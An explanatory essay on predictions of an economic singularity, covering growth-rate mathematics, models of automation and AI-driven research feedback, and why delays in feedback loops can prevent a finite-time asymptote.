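# Timing uncertainty in predictions of an economic singularity

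## What is an economic singularity?

An economic singularity is a lasting, self-reinforcing rise in economic growth far beyond historical rates. In the usual account, artificial intelligence (AI) might cause one. If machines could produce goods and ideas, some of their output could go into building more and better machines, which would raise growth further. The Yale economist William Nordhaus (2017), in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, places the singularity at the point where growth passes 20% a year. World output has grown by about 3% a year since 1900, according to Tom Davidson's (2021) *Report on Whether AI Could Drive Explosive Economic Growth*, which summarises his longer study for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving). Even China averaged only 9.5% a year during four decades of catching up with richer countries.

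### Growth rates and doubling times

Economists usually measure the size of the world economy by gross world product, the total value of the goods and services the world produces in a year. Its growth rate is the percentage increase from one year to the next. Each year's growth builds on the year before, so a growth rate is easier to grasp as a doubling time. At 3% a year, output doubles in about 23 years, at 20% in just under four, and at 30% in a little over two and a half. A century of growth at 3% multiplies output by about 19, and growth at 20% does the same in sixteen years. Ten thousand years ago, according to estimates Davidson cites, the world economy took around 3,000 years to double, though data from that far back are very uncertain.

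Growth is *exponential* if its percentage rate is constant, so that the doubling time stays the same. A savings account at 1% grows exponentially, and so would an economy that grew by 30% a year for ever, although people often use the word to mean "explosive". Growth is *super-exponential* if the percentage rate keeps rising without limit, so that doubling times shrink towards zero. Growth is *singular* if it is super-exponential and also reaches infinity at a finite date. On a graph, a singular curve has a vertical asymptote at that date, which is called the asymptote date and written t*. The most common form is *hyperbolic* growth, in which the quantity is inversely proportional to a power of the time left until t*.

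The table follows two imaginary economies. Both start with an output of 100 and a growth rate of 2.5% a year. The exponential economy keeps that rate, and its output always takes about 28 years to double. In the hyperbolic economy, output equals 4,000 divided by the number of years left until year 40. (The growth rates are those at the instant shown.)

| Year | Exponential: output | Hyperbola: output | Hyperbola: growth rate | Hyperbola: time to next doubling |
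| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 2.5% | 20 years |
| 10 | 128 | 133 | 3.3% | 15 years |
| 20 | 165 | 200 | 5% | 10 years |
| 30 | 212 | 400 | 10% | 5 years |
| 35 | 240 | 800 | 20% | 2.5 years |
| 39 | 265 | 4,000 | 100% | 6 months |
| 40 | 272 | infinite | infinite | none |

The two outputs differ by less than 4% after ten years, but after 39 years the hyperbolic one is fifteen times the other. Each doubling of the hyperbolic output takes half as long as the one before (20 years, then 10, then 5, then 2.5), so infinitely many doublings fit into 40 years and output reaches infinity.

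Growth can also accelerate forever without output becoming infinite on any date. If the growth rate rose by one percentage point every year, from 3% to 4% to 5% and so on, it would eventually exceed any given number, but output would still be finite at every date. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023), a review of the economic arguments, distinguishes models in which growth rates rise without bound from models in which output goes to infinity in finite time. Only models of the second kind have an asymptote date to predict.

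### Where the word came from

In mathematics, a singularity is a point where a function stops being well behaved, as 1/x does at x = 0. The mathematician Stanislaw Ulam (1958) applied the word to human history in his memoir *John von Neumann 1903-1957*. He recalled a conversation with von Neumann about the accelerating progress of technology, which seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which human affairs could not go on as before. Ulam did not make clear which of them chose the word, and he did not mention thinking machines or economic growth in that sentence.

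The idea of machines that design better machines comes from the statistician I. J. Good's 1965 paper *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. Good imagined a machine that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design better machines than people can, and those could design better ones still. He called the result an "intelligence explosion".

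Vernor Vinge's *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993) connected Ulam's term "singularity" with Good's machine. Vinge, a mathematician and science fiction writer, considered superhuman intelligence the essence of the singularity, and thought that von Neumann had still been thinking of ordinary progress. He described the event as a point "where our models must be discarded", which means that people living before it cannot work out what happens after it. The inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil, who had earlier argued that the pace of technological change tends to increase exponentially, brought the idea to a wide readership with *The Singularity Is Near* (2005).

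Nordhaus remarked that the standard discussion of the singularity in computer science contained no explicit economic analysis, and he set out to supply one. His hypothesis is that rapid growth in information technology and AI crosses some boundary, after which economic growth rises sharply as improvements cascade through the economy. This hypothesis can be tested against national accounts. Nordhaus compared it with American data running to the mid-2010s and concluded that the singularity was not near. The *American Economic Journal: Macroeconomics* published the final version, Nordhaus (2021), four years after the draft.

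### Three claims that people run together

People who discuss "the singularity" often mix the claims that machines will match people at almost all work, that AI will improve itself quickly, and that the whole economy will accelerate. There can be good evidence for one and poor evidence for another.

Herbert Simon, a pioneer of computer science and a leading economist, believed in 1965 that computers would become able to do anything a person can do, but he expected only a "continuing, but not greatly accelerated, rise in productivity". Nordhaus, who tells the story, thinks Simon drew the wrong conclusion, because productivity would probably accelerate a great deal if computers could do everything people do.

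Estimates of how much AI would raise growth depend on the model. The research organisation RAND simulated a world in which AI only assists people and one in which autonomous AI can completely replace human workers. Annual growth in gross domestic product (GDP, a single country's output) was on average 3.8 percentage points higher with autonomous AI. RAND presents its results as an upper bound because they assume that safe and well-behaved systems exist. The gain is enormous by ordinary standards, but adding it to growth of 2% or 3% still leaves growth far below 20%.

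Rapid progress in computing need not spread to the rest of the economy either. Nordhaus calculates that the cost of a standard computation fell by an average of 53% a year between 1940 and 2014. Over the same period, output per person in the leading economies kept growing at about 2% a year, the rate Open Philanthropy gives for the period since 1900. Nordhaus's explanation is that production also needs labour, energy and natural resources, and that consumers need things computers can't provide, such as food. The same limits could stop a rapidly self-improving AI from speeding up economic growth.

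The economy might also accelerate without any self-improvement in AI. Erdil and Besiroglu describe a model with no technological progress in which growth can still exceed 30% a year if digital workers are cheap enough for firms to build them in large numbers.

Whether progress in machines spreads to the rest of the economy depends heavily on the *elasticity of substitution*, which measures how readily one input can replace another in production. Suppose machines become 1% cheaper relative to workers. If the elasticity is 2, firms use about 2% more machines per worker, so spending on machines rises relative to wages. If it is 0.5, they use only about 0.5% more, and spending on machines falls relative to wages. The cheaper input can therefore come to dominate production when the elasticity is above 1, but when it is below 1, the input that stays scarce takes up a growing share of costs and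 limits growth. In Nordhaus's analysis, further improvements in computing then eventually stop mattering to the economy.

Two other quantities help show where the economy is heading. The *capital share* is the part of national income that goes to owners of capital (machines, buildings, software) rather than to workers. It should rise if machines are taking over production. Growth in *total factor productivity* (TFP) is the output growth that more labour or capital does not explain. If a country produces 1% more than last year with the same workers and equipment, its TFP has grown by 1%.

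### The two thresholds

Nordhaus set the threshold for his tests at growth of 20% a year. Davidson defines "explosive growth" as growth in gross world product of 30% a year, about ten times the present rate. In his example, the electrification of Britain and the United States, which took from 1880 to 1950, would have taken seven years at ten times the pace. Erdil and Besiroglu also use 30%, but they require output to exceed 130% of its highest level in any earlier year, so that a rebound after a disaster does not count. A single year of such growth would meet their definition, whereas an economic singularity requires rapid growth to continue.

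Both thresholds are conventions, and crossing either one is not evidence of an asymptote. An economy that jumped to 30% growth and stayed there would be growing exponentially, with no asymptote. On the hyperbolic path in the table, growth passes 20% five years before the asymptote and reaches 30% within the next two years, so the two definitions give nearly the same date. On a slower path, growth can accelerate greatly without reaching either threshold. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) includes a scenario in which world growth rises linearly from 2.07% a year in 2026 to 18% in 2045, nearly nine times the starting rate.

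### What an infinite value means

When a growth model has an asymptote, the infinite value at t* means that the model must have stopped describing the world by that date, not that anyone forecasts infinite output. The model could fail much earlier. For example, the hyperbolic economy in the table could stop following its curve in year 25, when growth is just under 7%, and stay at that rate permanently.

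Critics sometimes reject a growth model because it predicts infinite output. In the full study, Coefficient Giving's *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, Davidson replies that every model applies only within some range. Such a model would fail before output became infinite, for instance when the economy met physical limits, but it might still be informative up to that point. He adds that some models of explosive growth never predict infinite output. One is Nordhaus's, the best-known economic treatment of the "singularity", in which the growth rate rises without bound but output is finite at every date. Nordhaus, too, declines to push his result to what he calls "the absurd limit".

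The answer is fair, but if the curve must fail somewhere before t*, then t* is at most a limit on how long growth could keep accelerating in the same way, not the date of an event.

### A conditional claim and a dated forecast

The argument for an economic singularity is that growth will accelerate if machines can do certain things. To predict a date, a forecaster must also estimate when machines will be able to do them and how fast the process will run from there.

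Good made both a conditional claim and a forecast. His conditional claim was that an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines and so set off an intelligence explosion. In a passage that Vinge quotes, he also wrote that people would more likely than not build such a machine within the twentieth century. They did not, which refuted the forecast but did not affect the conditional claim. Vinge also made a forecast, saying that he would be surprised if superhuman intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. The later date is still a few years away.

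Davidson puts the chance that human-level AI arrives in time for growth to reach 30% by 2100 at more than 30%, and the chance that explosive growth follows, given such AI, at more than one in three. Multiplying these gives at least 10%. Erdil and Besiroglu likewise conclude that AI able to substitute broadly for human labour could plausibly speed up growth tenfold, but they warn that regulation and shortages of inputs such as land and energy make high confidence unwarranted. *AI and explosive growth redux*, published later by their research institute, Epoch AI, reports a shift towards the view that explosive growth could occur in a wider range of scenarios than its researchers had thought, though that view does not imply any particular date.

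Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, has instead made a dated forecast, suggesting that growth could reach 30% a year by the end of this decade. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* models this as world output growing at its historical trend of 2.07% a year until the end of 2026, then by 15% in 2027 and 30% a year from 2028 onwards. On that path the world economy would be about two and a half times as large in 2030 as in 2026, compared with about 9% larger on the historical trend. Ordinary statistics will show within a few years whether that happened. If it did not, the conditional argument could still be sound.

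Whether growth would feed on itself once machines could do the work is a separate question from when that would happen. Someone who accepts the logic still has to estimate the date from evidence about what machines can do and how quickly economies put them to use.

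## Why does the argument for a singularity persuade?

The argument persuades largely because it draws on a standard result in growth theory. If a country doubles its workers, machines and land, it can run a second copy of its old economy, so its output doubles. It doesn't need a second copy of its ideas, because any number of people can use the same design for a steam engine at once. If the country also has better ideas, its output more than doubles. Economists call this increasing returns.

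Growth can feed on itself if an economy can turn its output into more of every input that matters. Any economy can turn output into machines and pay people to look for ideas. Labour is the difficult input, because people used to have more children when the economy grew but no longer do. The case for a singularity is that machines could make up for the missing workers.

### More people, more ideas

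For most of history, the number of workers grew as technology improved. *Population Growth and Technological Change*, by the economist Michael Kremer (1993), models a world in which better technology feeds more people, who then invent better technology. Following Thomas Malthus, Kremer assumed that population rises whenever income per person is above a fixed level and falls whenever it is below, so technology determines how many people can live. He also assumed that a person's chance of inventing something does not depend on the size of the population. Twice as many people therefore have twice as many ideas, and everyone can use all of them.

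Output is A × p^α, where A is the level of technology and p is population. Land is fixed, so each extra worker adds less output, which means α is below 1. Income per person is output divided by p, and if it always returns to the same level, p must be proportional to A^(1/(1-α)). With α at two-thirds, a 1% improvement in technology raises population by about 3%. Technology grows at a percentage rate proportional to population, so the percentage growth rate of population is also proportional to population. Doubling the number of people therefore doubles the rate.

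This is one case of the equation dA/dt = kA^r, in which the speed at which a quantity A increases depends on its current size. The power r is the *feedback exponent*. Dividing both sides by A gives the percentage growth rate, kA^(r-1), which rises with A if r is above 1, stays constant if r is 1, and falls if r is below 1. In this equation, any r above 1 makes growth singular. In Kremer's simple model, r is 2 for both population and output.

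The historical record roughly fits the model. By Kremer's figures, the 4 million people alive in 10,000 BC increased by about 0.0045% a year, and the 3 billion alive in 1960 by about 2%. Between those dates, population rose about 750-fold and its growth rate about 450-fold. Population estimates for the distant past are little better than guesses, but Kremer also found that, among societies that could have had no technological contact with one another, those that started with more people went on to have faster growth in technology and population.

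The model assumes that ideas never get harder to find, which is doubtful, so Kremer tried a more general research equation by the economist Charles Jones. In one extreme case, each invention adds a fixed amount to technology rather than a fixed percentage, so each new invention raises technology by a smaller percentage than the last. The exponent for population then drops from 2 to about 1.67, which is still above 1. Diminishing returns weaken this loop but don't stop it, because population responds so strongly to technology.

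More ideas still meant more output, but the loop broke at a different link when more output stopped leading to more people. From about 1880, families in the leading economies had fewer children as they grew richer, a change known as the demographic transition. World population growth fell from 2% a year in the 1960s to 1.8% in the 1980s while the population itself kept rising, the opposite of what the simple model predicts. A fuller version of the model can account for this by assuming that population takes time to catch up with technology, so incomes rise slowly and people choose smaller families once they are rich enough.

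In a 2021 report for Open Philanthropy, Davidson uses this break to explain why growth in the richest countries has been steady since 1900. Machines and technology could still accumulate, but the returns to those two alone were not increasing. Growth stayed steady because the rising number of researchers balanced the rising difficulty of research, as Jones described in 1995. Davidson thinks there is about a 75% chance that a theory of this kind correctly explains the modern record.

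The same theory leads to opposite forecasts for this century. If researchers are still human, slower population growth means fewer new researchers, and growth in output per person declines. If AI systems can replace people in production and research, the old feedback loop returns with AI systems in place of people. More ideas raise output, more output pays for more AI systems, and those systems produce more ideas. Factories can build as many computers as buyers will pay for, so labour again increases with output. The Open Philanthropy report concludes that explosive growth by 2100 is "plausible but far from certain", and it treats stagnation as highly plausible too.

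A sceptic can question the growth theory as well as the claims about AI. In most of these models, growth is exponential only if r equals exactly 1, yet exponential growth lasted for more than a century, so perhaps some mechanism keeps it stable. Pietro Peretto proposed in 2020 that new firms keep entering the market and spread research effort more thinly, which offsets the increasing returns. Davidson thinks the model has implausible consequences (the number of firms would have to grow faster than the population), but it slightly raised his expectation of continued exponential growth.

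The experts in the survey he consulted did not expect anything dramatic either. On average, they forecast that output per person would grow by 2.1% a year up to 2100, and all of them put the chance of average growth above 5% at no more than about one in ten. The survey is weaker evidence than it looks, because its organisers showed the experts growth rates for the twentieth century only and told them nothing about earlier acceleration or about advanced AI.

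### Machines in place of workers

Nordhaus's model leaves out the ideas loop. Technology improves at a constant rate for reasons outside the model, and growth accelerates only if production shifts from workers to machines. Firms make a single product from labour and "information capital", which means computers and software. Labour grows slowly or not at all, while computers and software get better every year. Firms invest a fixed fraction of output in more information capital.

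Output growth in this model is an average of the growth of machines (in quality and in number), weighted by the capital share, and the growth of labour, weighted by the remaining share. The outcome therefore depends on whether the capital share rises or falls as machines become abundant, which the elasticity of substitution determines.

The table shows this for a standard production function. Labour is constant, machines and workers each start with half of income, and "machine input" combines the number of machines with their quality.

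| Elasticity of substitution | Output after machine input rises 1,000-fold | Output after it rises 1,000,000-fold | Capital share after the 1,000-fold rise |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 2 times | 2 times | 0.1% |
| 1 | 32 times | 1,000 times | 50% |
| 2 | 266 times | 250,000 times | 97% |

At an elasticity of 0.5, unlimited machines can at most double output, because workers are the only scarce input. Growth in output per person tends towards zero. At an elasticity of exactly 1, the capital share never changes and growth settles at a constant rate. If the capital share were a third and machine quality improved by 10% a year, output per worker would grow by 5% a year, which is very fast but still exponential.

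If the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour is above 1, capital's share of income approaches 100%. Labour stops mattering, and output becomes proportional to the number of machines multiplied by their quality. Because each machine produces more every year and a fixed fraction of output goes into building machines, the stock of machines grows at an ever higher percentage rate. The growth rate eventually rises exponentially. Wages also rise faster and faster, even as the workers' share of income shrinks towards zero.

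Nordhaus could not settle which case applies, because estimates of the elasticity between capital and labour lie so close to 1 that he could not reliably distinguish them from it. In *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, Aghion, Jones and Jones give a reason to doubt the explosive case, at least for research. They treat an elasticity below 1 between machines and researchers as the natural assumption, because if it were above 1, the ordinary accumulation of machines would make growth explode with no further automation.

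An elasticity below 1 makes every task a potential bottleneck. Aghion and colleagues call this "weak link" production, because the scarcest task limits total output. The economist William Baumol described a related pattern in the 1960s, now called Baumol's cost disease. When an industry's productivity grows quickly, its products become cheaper and take a smaller share of spending. Industries that improve slowly take a larger share, so they come to determine overall growth. On this account, power stations, which have improved only modestly since the Second World War, limit growth more than computers, which have become about a hundred billion times faster.

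The cost disease has been mild so far. Nordhaus examined 89 categories of American consumption between 1929 and 2012 and found that the goods whose prices fell fastest took a slightly smaller share of spending. This slowed growth in total consumption by only about 0.1 percentage points a year. The effect could become much stronger if AI made some goods almost free while others stayed as expensive as before.

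People who expect acceleration reply that automation keeps removing bottlenecks. In an economy where the elasticity of substitution between tasks is 0.5, machines might take over 90% of the tasks and perform them in unlimited quantities. Output would rise tenfold if only the workers already doing the remaining tasks kept working on them. It would rise a hundredfold if all the displaced workers joined them, because each remaining task would then have ten times as many workers. Output would then stop growing until machines took over more tasks.

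If machines take over 1% of the remaining human tasks every year, this economy grows steadily at about 2% a year. In a simulation of this kind by Aghion and colleagues, automation approached 100% of tasks, yet growth remained exponential and capital received only about a third of income. Two centuries of automation are therefore compatible with steady growth, and automating nearly every task need not cause explosive growth.

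Automating the last task is different in kind from automating earlier ones. In Nordhaus's example, removing one of an aircraft's two pilots doubles output per pilot, but removing the only pilot means that flying no longer needs pilots. When machines do all the work of making goods, labour can't limit output, and continuing technical progress makes growth accelerate. If machines also do all the research, and existing ideas help them to find new ones, the equations in Aghion and colleagues give infinite incomes at a finite date. Charles Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, accepts that there is a case for treating this as different from earlier automation, because automating intelligence arguably has broader effects than electricity or semiconductors did.

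There may never be a last task to automate, however. Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo modelled an economy in which innovation creates new and more complex tasks while machines take over old ones. People are initially better than machines at the new tasks. If new tasks appear as fast as old ones are automated, the automated share of the economy and the growth rate both stay constant. Nobody wrote software in 1900, and by the time AI can do today's jobs, there may be others that nobody has thought of yet.

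Nordhaus answers that the objection about people inventing new tasks applies to earlier machines. Superintelligent machines would take over the work of automating tasks, and could then automate them faster than people invented new ones. He calls this reasoning highly speculative, but it does address the objection's weak point. A new task employs people only while they do it better or more cheaply than machines, and a machine that could learn any new job as quickly as a person would compete for it from the start.

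Energy and materials would still be scarce even if labour were not. Nordhaus replies that the economy can use them more efficiently, and that efficiency could rise as fast as production. The early computer ENIAC drew about 150 kilowatts, whereas a desktop computer in the mid-2010s drew about 75 watts, and the energy needed for each operation had fallen by a factor of around ten trillion. But computing is the most favourable example. Carnot's theorem limits the fraction of heat that any engine can turn into useful work, and Aghion and colleagues point out that no amount of intelligence would change such laws. These limits would eventually end an acceleration, but they would not prevent it from starting.

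### AI research on AI

Good's intelligence explosion needs only a small part of the economy, the part that develops AI. Toby Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, explains how recent papers have adapted Jones's 1995 theory to this loop. Jones's equation is

dA/dt = δL^λ A^(1-β)

Here A is the level of technology, L is the amount of research labour and δ is the productivity of each researcher. The exponent λ measures how well research can be divided among more people. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make twice as much progress, and if it is lower, they partly duplicate each other's work. The exponent β, which is above 0, measures how quickly new ideas get harder to find. With a constant number of researchers, the growth rate of A falls as A rises, so technology grows more slowly than exponentially.

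For AI, let A be the efficiency of the software, meaning how much work AI systems can do with a given amount of computing power. If AI systems do all the research, and C is the computing power on which they run, then research labour is

L = CA

Twice the efficiency gives twice as many AI researchers on the same computers. Putting this into Jones's equation gives

dA/dt = δ(CA)^λ A^(1-β) = δC^λ A^(1+λ-β)

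If computing power is constant, this is the equation dA/dt = kA^r again, with

r = 1 + λ - β

Growth is singular if λ exceeds β, exponential if they are equal, and slower than exponential if λ is smaller. Ideas can therefore get harder to find without stopping the loop, as long as the extra AI researchers more than make up for it.

Suppose λ is 0.8 and β is 0.5, so r is 1.3. Each doubling of efficiency then raises the growth rate by about 23%, and the next doubling takes 19% less time. Infinitely many doublings would take a little over five times as long as the first one. If the two values were swapped, r would be 0.7 and each doubling would take longer than the one before.

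Some papers use r for the ratio λ/β. The ratio and the exponent pass 1 at the same point, but in the example the ratio is 1.6 and the exponent is 1.3. Only the exponent can go into dA/dt = kA^r, so from here on, r means the exponent.

The derivation makes several simplifications. Ord points out that it describes an increase in the amount of AI labour but not in the intelligence of AI, which is what Good had in mind. He therefore regards it as something of a lower bound, since AI systems could also research how to raise their own intelligence. In the equation, every improvement speeds up research immediately, but in practice each round of the loop takes some *generation time*.

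The conventional way to find out whether λ exceeds β is to divide the past growth rate of software efficiency by the growth rate of research effort. If efficiency has grown steadily, the result equals λ/β. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* describes the reasoning that if efficiency has grown faster than research effort, this is a sign that returns are strong enough for the loop to explode. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* concludes that AI software probably has improved faster than research effort has grown. If so, AI systems that had fully automated AI development might produce dramatically better ones within months, without extra computing power.

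This test relies on the behaviour of human research teams that grew over years. If a laboratory suddenly had a million AI researchers, many of them might be waiting for the same experiment to finish, which would make λ lower than the historical figure. It is also uncertain how much harder new ideas will become to find. Human researchers must spend longer learning what earlier generations discovered, and Aghion and colleagues note that an AI system able to absorb far more knowledge might escape this burden. But they also point out that if the easy discoveries have run out, better researchers can't bring them back.

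AI could speed up its own progress through three feedback loops: improving AI software, helping to design better chips, and generating profits that pay for more chip factories. Forethought's *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?* gives subjective estimates of the chance that each loop could sustain accelerating progress alone: about 50% for software, 65% for chip technology and 80% for chip production. Software has the lowest estimate, but it is the only loop that requires no new hardware.

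### From better AI to a faster economy

An intelligence explosion would not automatically cause an economic singularity. Aghion and colleagues divide tasks into cognitive and physical, and assume an AI system can improve itself without limit at the cognitive ones. If physical tasks remain essential, the direct effect on output may be modest. Output reaches a singularity only if the superintelligent AI also finds ways to raise productivity at physical tasks without limit. They say their equation for this could be wrong.

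They also found that partial automation can be enough for a singularity when the elasticity between tasks is exactly 1, because no single task can then hold back the rest. Suppose that output is proportional to the stock of ideas, and that a given research effort adds the same amount to that stock however large it already is. Growth is then singular if the automated shares of goods production and research add up to more than 100%, for instance 60% and 50%. Jones later noted that the last step of their published proof was wrong and credited Philip Trammell with a correct one, so the result stands.

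Davidson has since worked out a more detailed version with the economists Basil Halperin, Thomas Houlden and Anton Korinek. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, model an economy in which several sectors do research and each sector's discoveries raise the productivity of research in the others. Automation strengthens that technological loop. It also strengthens an economic loop, in which higher output pays for more research and more computers. Growth becomes "explosive" if the two loops together outweigh the rising difficulty of ideas. (They use the word for super-exponential growth, not for growth above 30% a year.)

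Three pieces of information decide the matter in this model: labour's present share of income, how fast returns to research diminish in each technology sector, and the share of tasks that machines perform in each sector. For the returns to research the four used published estimates, including a 2020 study by Nicholas Bloom and colleagues of whether ideas are getting harder to find and a 2024 study by Anson Ho and colleagues of progress in language-model algorithms. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, in *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, a column for general readers, report what follows:

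- Growth becomes explosive if machines take over 13% of tasks in every sector.
- Automating 8% of tasks would already double the economy's steady growth rate.
- Automating a task in hardware research does about ten times as much to bring on explosive growth as automating one in the production of final goods, because returns to hardware research have diminished much more slowly.

In one simple simulation, complete automation of software research and 5% automation everywhere else produced a singularity within six years. But an economy barely over the threshold might take many decades to reach one.

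Thirteen per cent is a surprisingly small number, and it depends heavily on the model's assumption that the elasticity between tasks is 1. Suppose machines perform tasks that make up 13% of production, and then do a thousand times as much of each. With an elasticity of 1, output rises to about two and a half times its old level, and further increases in machine work keep raising it. With an elasticity of 0.5, output could never rise by more than about 15% unless workers moved to other tasks or machines took over more of them. Nobody knows the elasticity precisely, and a modest change in it makes the difference between an explosion in output and a small, one-off gain.

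Davidson and colleagues accept that bottlenecks are important in the economics of AI. They cite Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti, who argue in a 2026 paper on weak links that as the number of AI workers grows, each additional one would be less valuable, so the boost to growth would fade. Davidson and colleagues reply that automation can outpace this effect if machines take over new tasks fast enough. The reply is mathematically sound, but it replaces the modest requirement of 13% with a demanding one, since automation would have to continue fast enough through the tasks that are hardest to automate.

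Human incentives could also slow the process while some steps in research still need people. In another model by Aghion and colleagues, machines carry out the first step of each innovation and people must complete the second. If machines work so quickly that every innovation becomes obsolete almost immediately, nobody profits from completing one, and innovation tapers off.

### Theory and unmeasured facts

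The statements on the left follow from the models. Whether they apply to the real economy depends on the facts on the right, which nobody has yet measured for an economy in which AI does most of the work.

| What theory establishes | What remains to be measured |
| --- | --- |
| If output buys AI systems that can replace workers and researchers, the old ideas loop closes again. | Whether AI can replace people at these jobs or only assist them |
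| If the elasticity of substitution stays above 1, machines take over production and growth accelerates. Below 1, the remaining human tasks hold growth back. | The elasticity when machines are far more abundant than now (past estimates are near 1) |
| If AI does all AI research on fixed computing power, growth in software efficiency is singular when λ exceeds β. | The values of λ and β when the researchers are AI systems |
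| If tasks are weak links, growth explodes only when automation is complete or proceeds fast enough. | Which essential tasks resist automation, and how quickly people create new ones |
| If energy and materials are scarce, output can keep accelerating only while efficiency keeps up with it. | How far efficiency can improve outside computing before physical limits stop it |

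## Does self-reinforcing growth have to reach a vertical asymptote?

In the equation dA/dt = kA^r, A reaches infinity at a finite date whenever the feedback exponent r is above 1. But Ord found that when a model includes the time each round of feedback takes, growth normally accelerates without limit while staying finite at every date.

### Adding up the time to infinity

Economists raise A to a power largely because it is convenient. Ord puts a general function in its place:

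dA/dt = f(A)

Here f(A) is the speed of improvement when capability is at level A. A small step upwards, dA, takes a time of dA/f(A), just as a journey takes distance divided by speed. The asymptote date is the sum of these times over every level from the starting point, A₀, to infinity:

t* = ∫ dA/f(A), from A₀ to ∞

If the sum is finite, growth is singular. If it is infinite, A eventually passes every finite level but never reaches infinity. Ord calls this the *blow-up condition*. f(A) must also stay above zero, because A would stop rising at any level where f(A) fell to zero. *A Mathematical Framework for AI Singularity* (Jafari, Ozcinar and Anbarjafari, 2025) uses the same test, which mathematicians call Osgood's criterion.

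Suppose A starts at 1 and time is measured in years. If f(A) = A², the first doubling takes half a year, the second a quarter and the third an eighth, so A reaches infinity after exactly one year. If f(A) = A, every doubling takes about eight months, so A never reaches infinity.

The function f(A) = A log A lies between these two. Its percentage growth rate is log A, which rises without limit, so growth is super-exponential. But A always takes about eight months to square. Starting from 10, it reaches 100, then 10,000, then 100 million. After ten squarings, in just under seven years, A is a 1 followed by 1,024 zeros. Reaching infinity would take infinitely many squarings, and therefore infinite time, so there is no vertical asymptote.

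A loop could behave like this if A were the number of AI researchers and they learned a little from one another, so that each one's contribution rose with the logarithm of A. Ord notes that Kurzweil preferred this form to higher powers of A because it avoids an asymptote. Although Kurzweil is associated with the word "singularity", he doubted that a finite world could produce infinite knowledge.

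Only a narrow range of continuous equations produces this kind of growth, though. Raising the logarithm to the power 1.01 brings the asymptote back. If continuous equations described growth completely, this kind would be little more than a curiosity.

### Feedback in rounds

Each round of real feedback takes time. If a microphone stands 30 metres from a loudspeaker, sound takes about a tenth of a second to travel between them, so the volume rises in steps of that length. These steps are short enough that a continuous equation describes the noise well enough. In AI development, a step can last months or years, because somebody has to design, train and test each system before it can help to build the next one.

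Suppose every round takes a year. By any given date, the loop has completed a finite number of rounds and each has added a finite amount, so A is finite, however large the improvements are. If each round adds A² to A, starting from 1, then A grows to 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and 3,263,442 over the first five years. The continuous equation with the same f(A) reaches infinity after one year, because every gain immediately starts producing further gains, so gains can compound infinitely often before t*.

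Ord proves that growth in rounds reaches a vertical asymptote exactly when infinitely many rounds fit into a finite time and the gains from those rounds add up without bound. The first condition requires the rounds to get shorter quickly enough. If they take a year, half a year, a third of a year and so on, the first thousand take about seven and a half years and the first million about fourteen, and the total grows without limit. If the first round takes a year and each later one takes half as long as the one before, all of them together take two years.

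Satisfying one condition by a wide margin can't make up for failing the other. Ord illustrates this with two loops, which I restate in years with A starting at 1.

In one feedback loop that starts with A = 1, the nth round takes 1/n years and multiplies A by 2^A. A has 620 digits after four rounds, or just over two years, but it never reaches an asymptote. In another loop with the same starting value, the nth round takes 1/n^1.01 years and adds 1/n to A. This loop reaches an asymptote after about a hundred years, but A has grown only about seventyfold after fifty. Knowing whether growth has an asymptote is therefore little help in judging how fast it is over any period that people care about.

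### Solomonoff's example

In 1985 the AI pioneer Ray Solomonoff described a feedback loop in which the time per improvement shrinks toward zero. In Ord's retelling, computers double in speed every two years, and AI researchers running on those computers take over the work of improving them. Once the computers are twice as fast, so are the researchers, and the next doubling takes half as long. The doublings take two years, one year, six months, three months and so on, and speed reaches infinity at the end of year 4.

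The roboticist Hans Moravec later found that an asymptote doesn't require speed to grow exponentially from one generation of machines to the next. The rounds shrink quickly enough if the nth generation is n² times as fast as the first, but not if it is only n times as fast.

Now suppose that every doubling takes at least some minimum time, however fast the researchers think. The table shows computer speed as a multiple of its starting value, counting only completed doublings.

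| Year | Every doubling takes two years | Minimum of six months | Minimum of three months | Minimum of one month | No minimum |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 4 | 4 | 16 | 32 | 64 | infinite |
| 5 | 4 | 64 | 512 | 262,144 | none |
| 6 | 8 | 256 | 8,192 | about 1 billion | none |

With a minimum doubling time of three months, speed is 32 times its starting value at year 4 and 8,192 times at year 6. Once the minimum is reached, speed grows at a constant rate of sixteenfold a year, which is exponential growth and has no vertical asymptote. Solomonoff's model would still have been exactly right until three months before the infinity it predicts, because the minimum has no effect before then.

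### Does the result survive in other models?

Li, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *The Singularity Has a Distribution*, cite Ord's paper and study delay with a continuous equation. In their model, the amount of AI research labour depends on how good the software was some months earlier, because improvements take time to deploy. They prove that any fixed delay, however short, rules out an asymptote, no matter how strong the feedback is.

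This illustration sets λ, the returns to research labour, at 1.40 and β, the rate at which ideas get harder to find, at 1.01. These are the central estimates in the working paper *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026). They are generous values, since a λ above 1 means that twice as many researchers make more than twice as much progress, and Ord takes λ to be 1 at most. Without a delay, software efficiency that starts out doubling about every four and a half months would reach infinity in about 17 months. With a three-month delay it stays finite, but its logarithm eventually doubles every 6.4 months. At that rate, software that had become 100 times as efficient would be 10,000 times as efficient 6.4 months later, and 100 million times as efficient after another 6.4 months.

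Growth can still reach a vertical asymptote when progress comes in separate steps. Li and colleagues also model improvements that arrive one at a time, at random moments, and take effect immediately. Improvements arrive more often as the software gets better. In this model an asymptote is certain whenever λ exceeds β, because the waits between improvements shrink towards zero. The models differ in whether any part of the loop takes a minimum amount of time.

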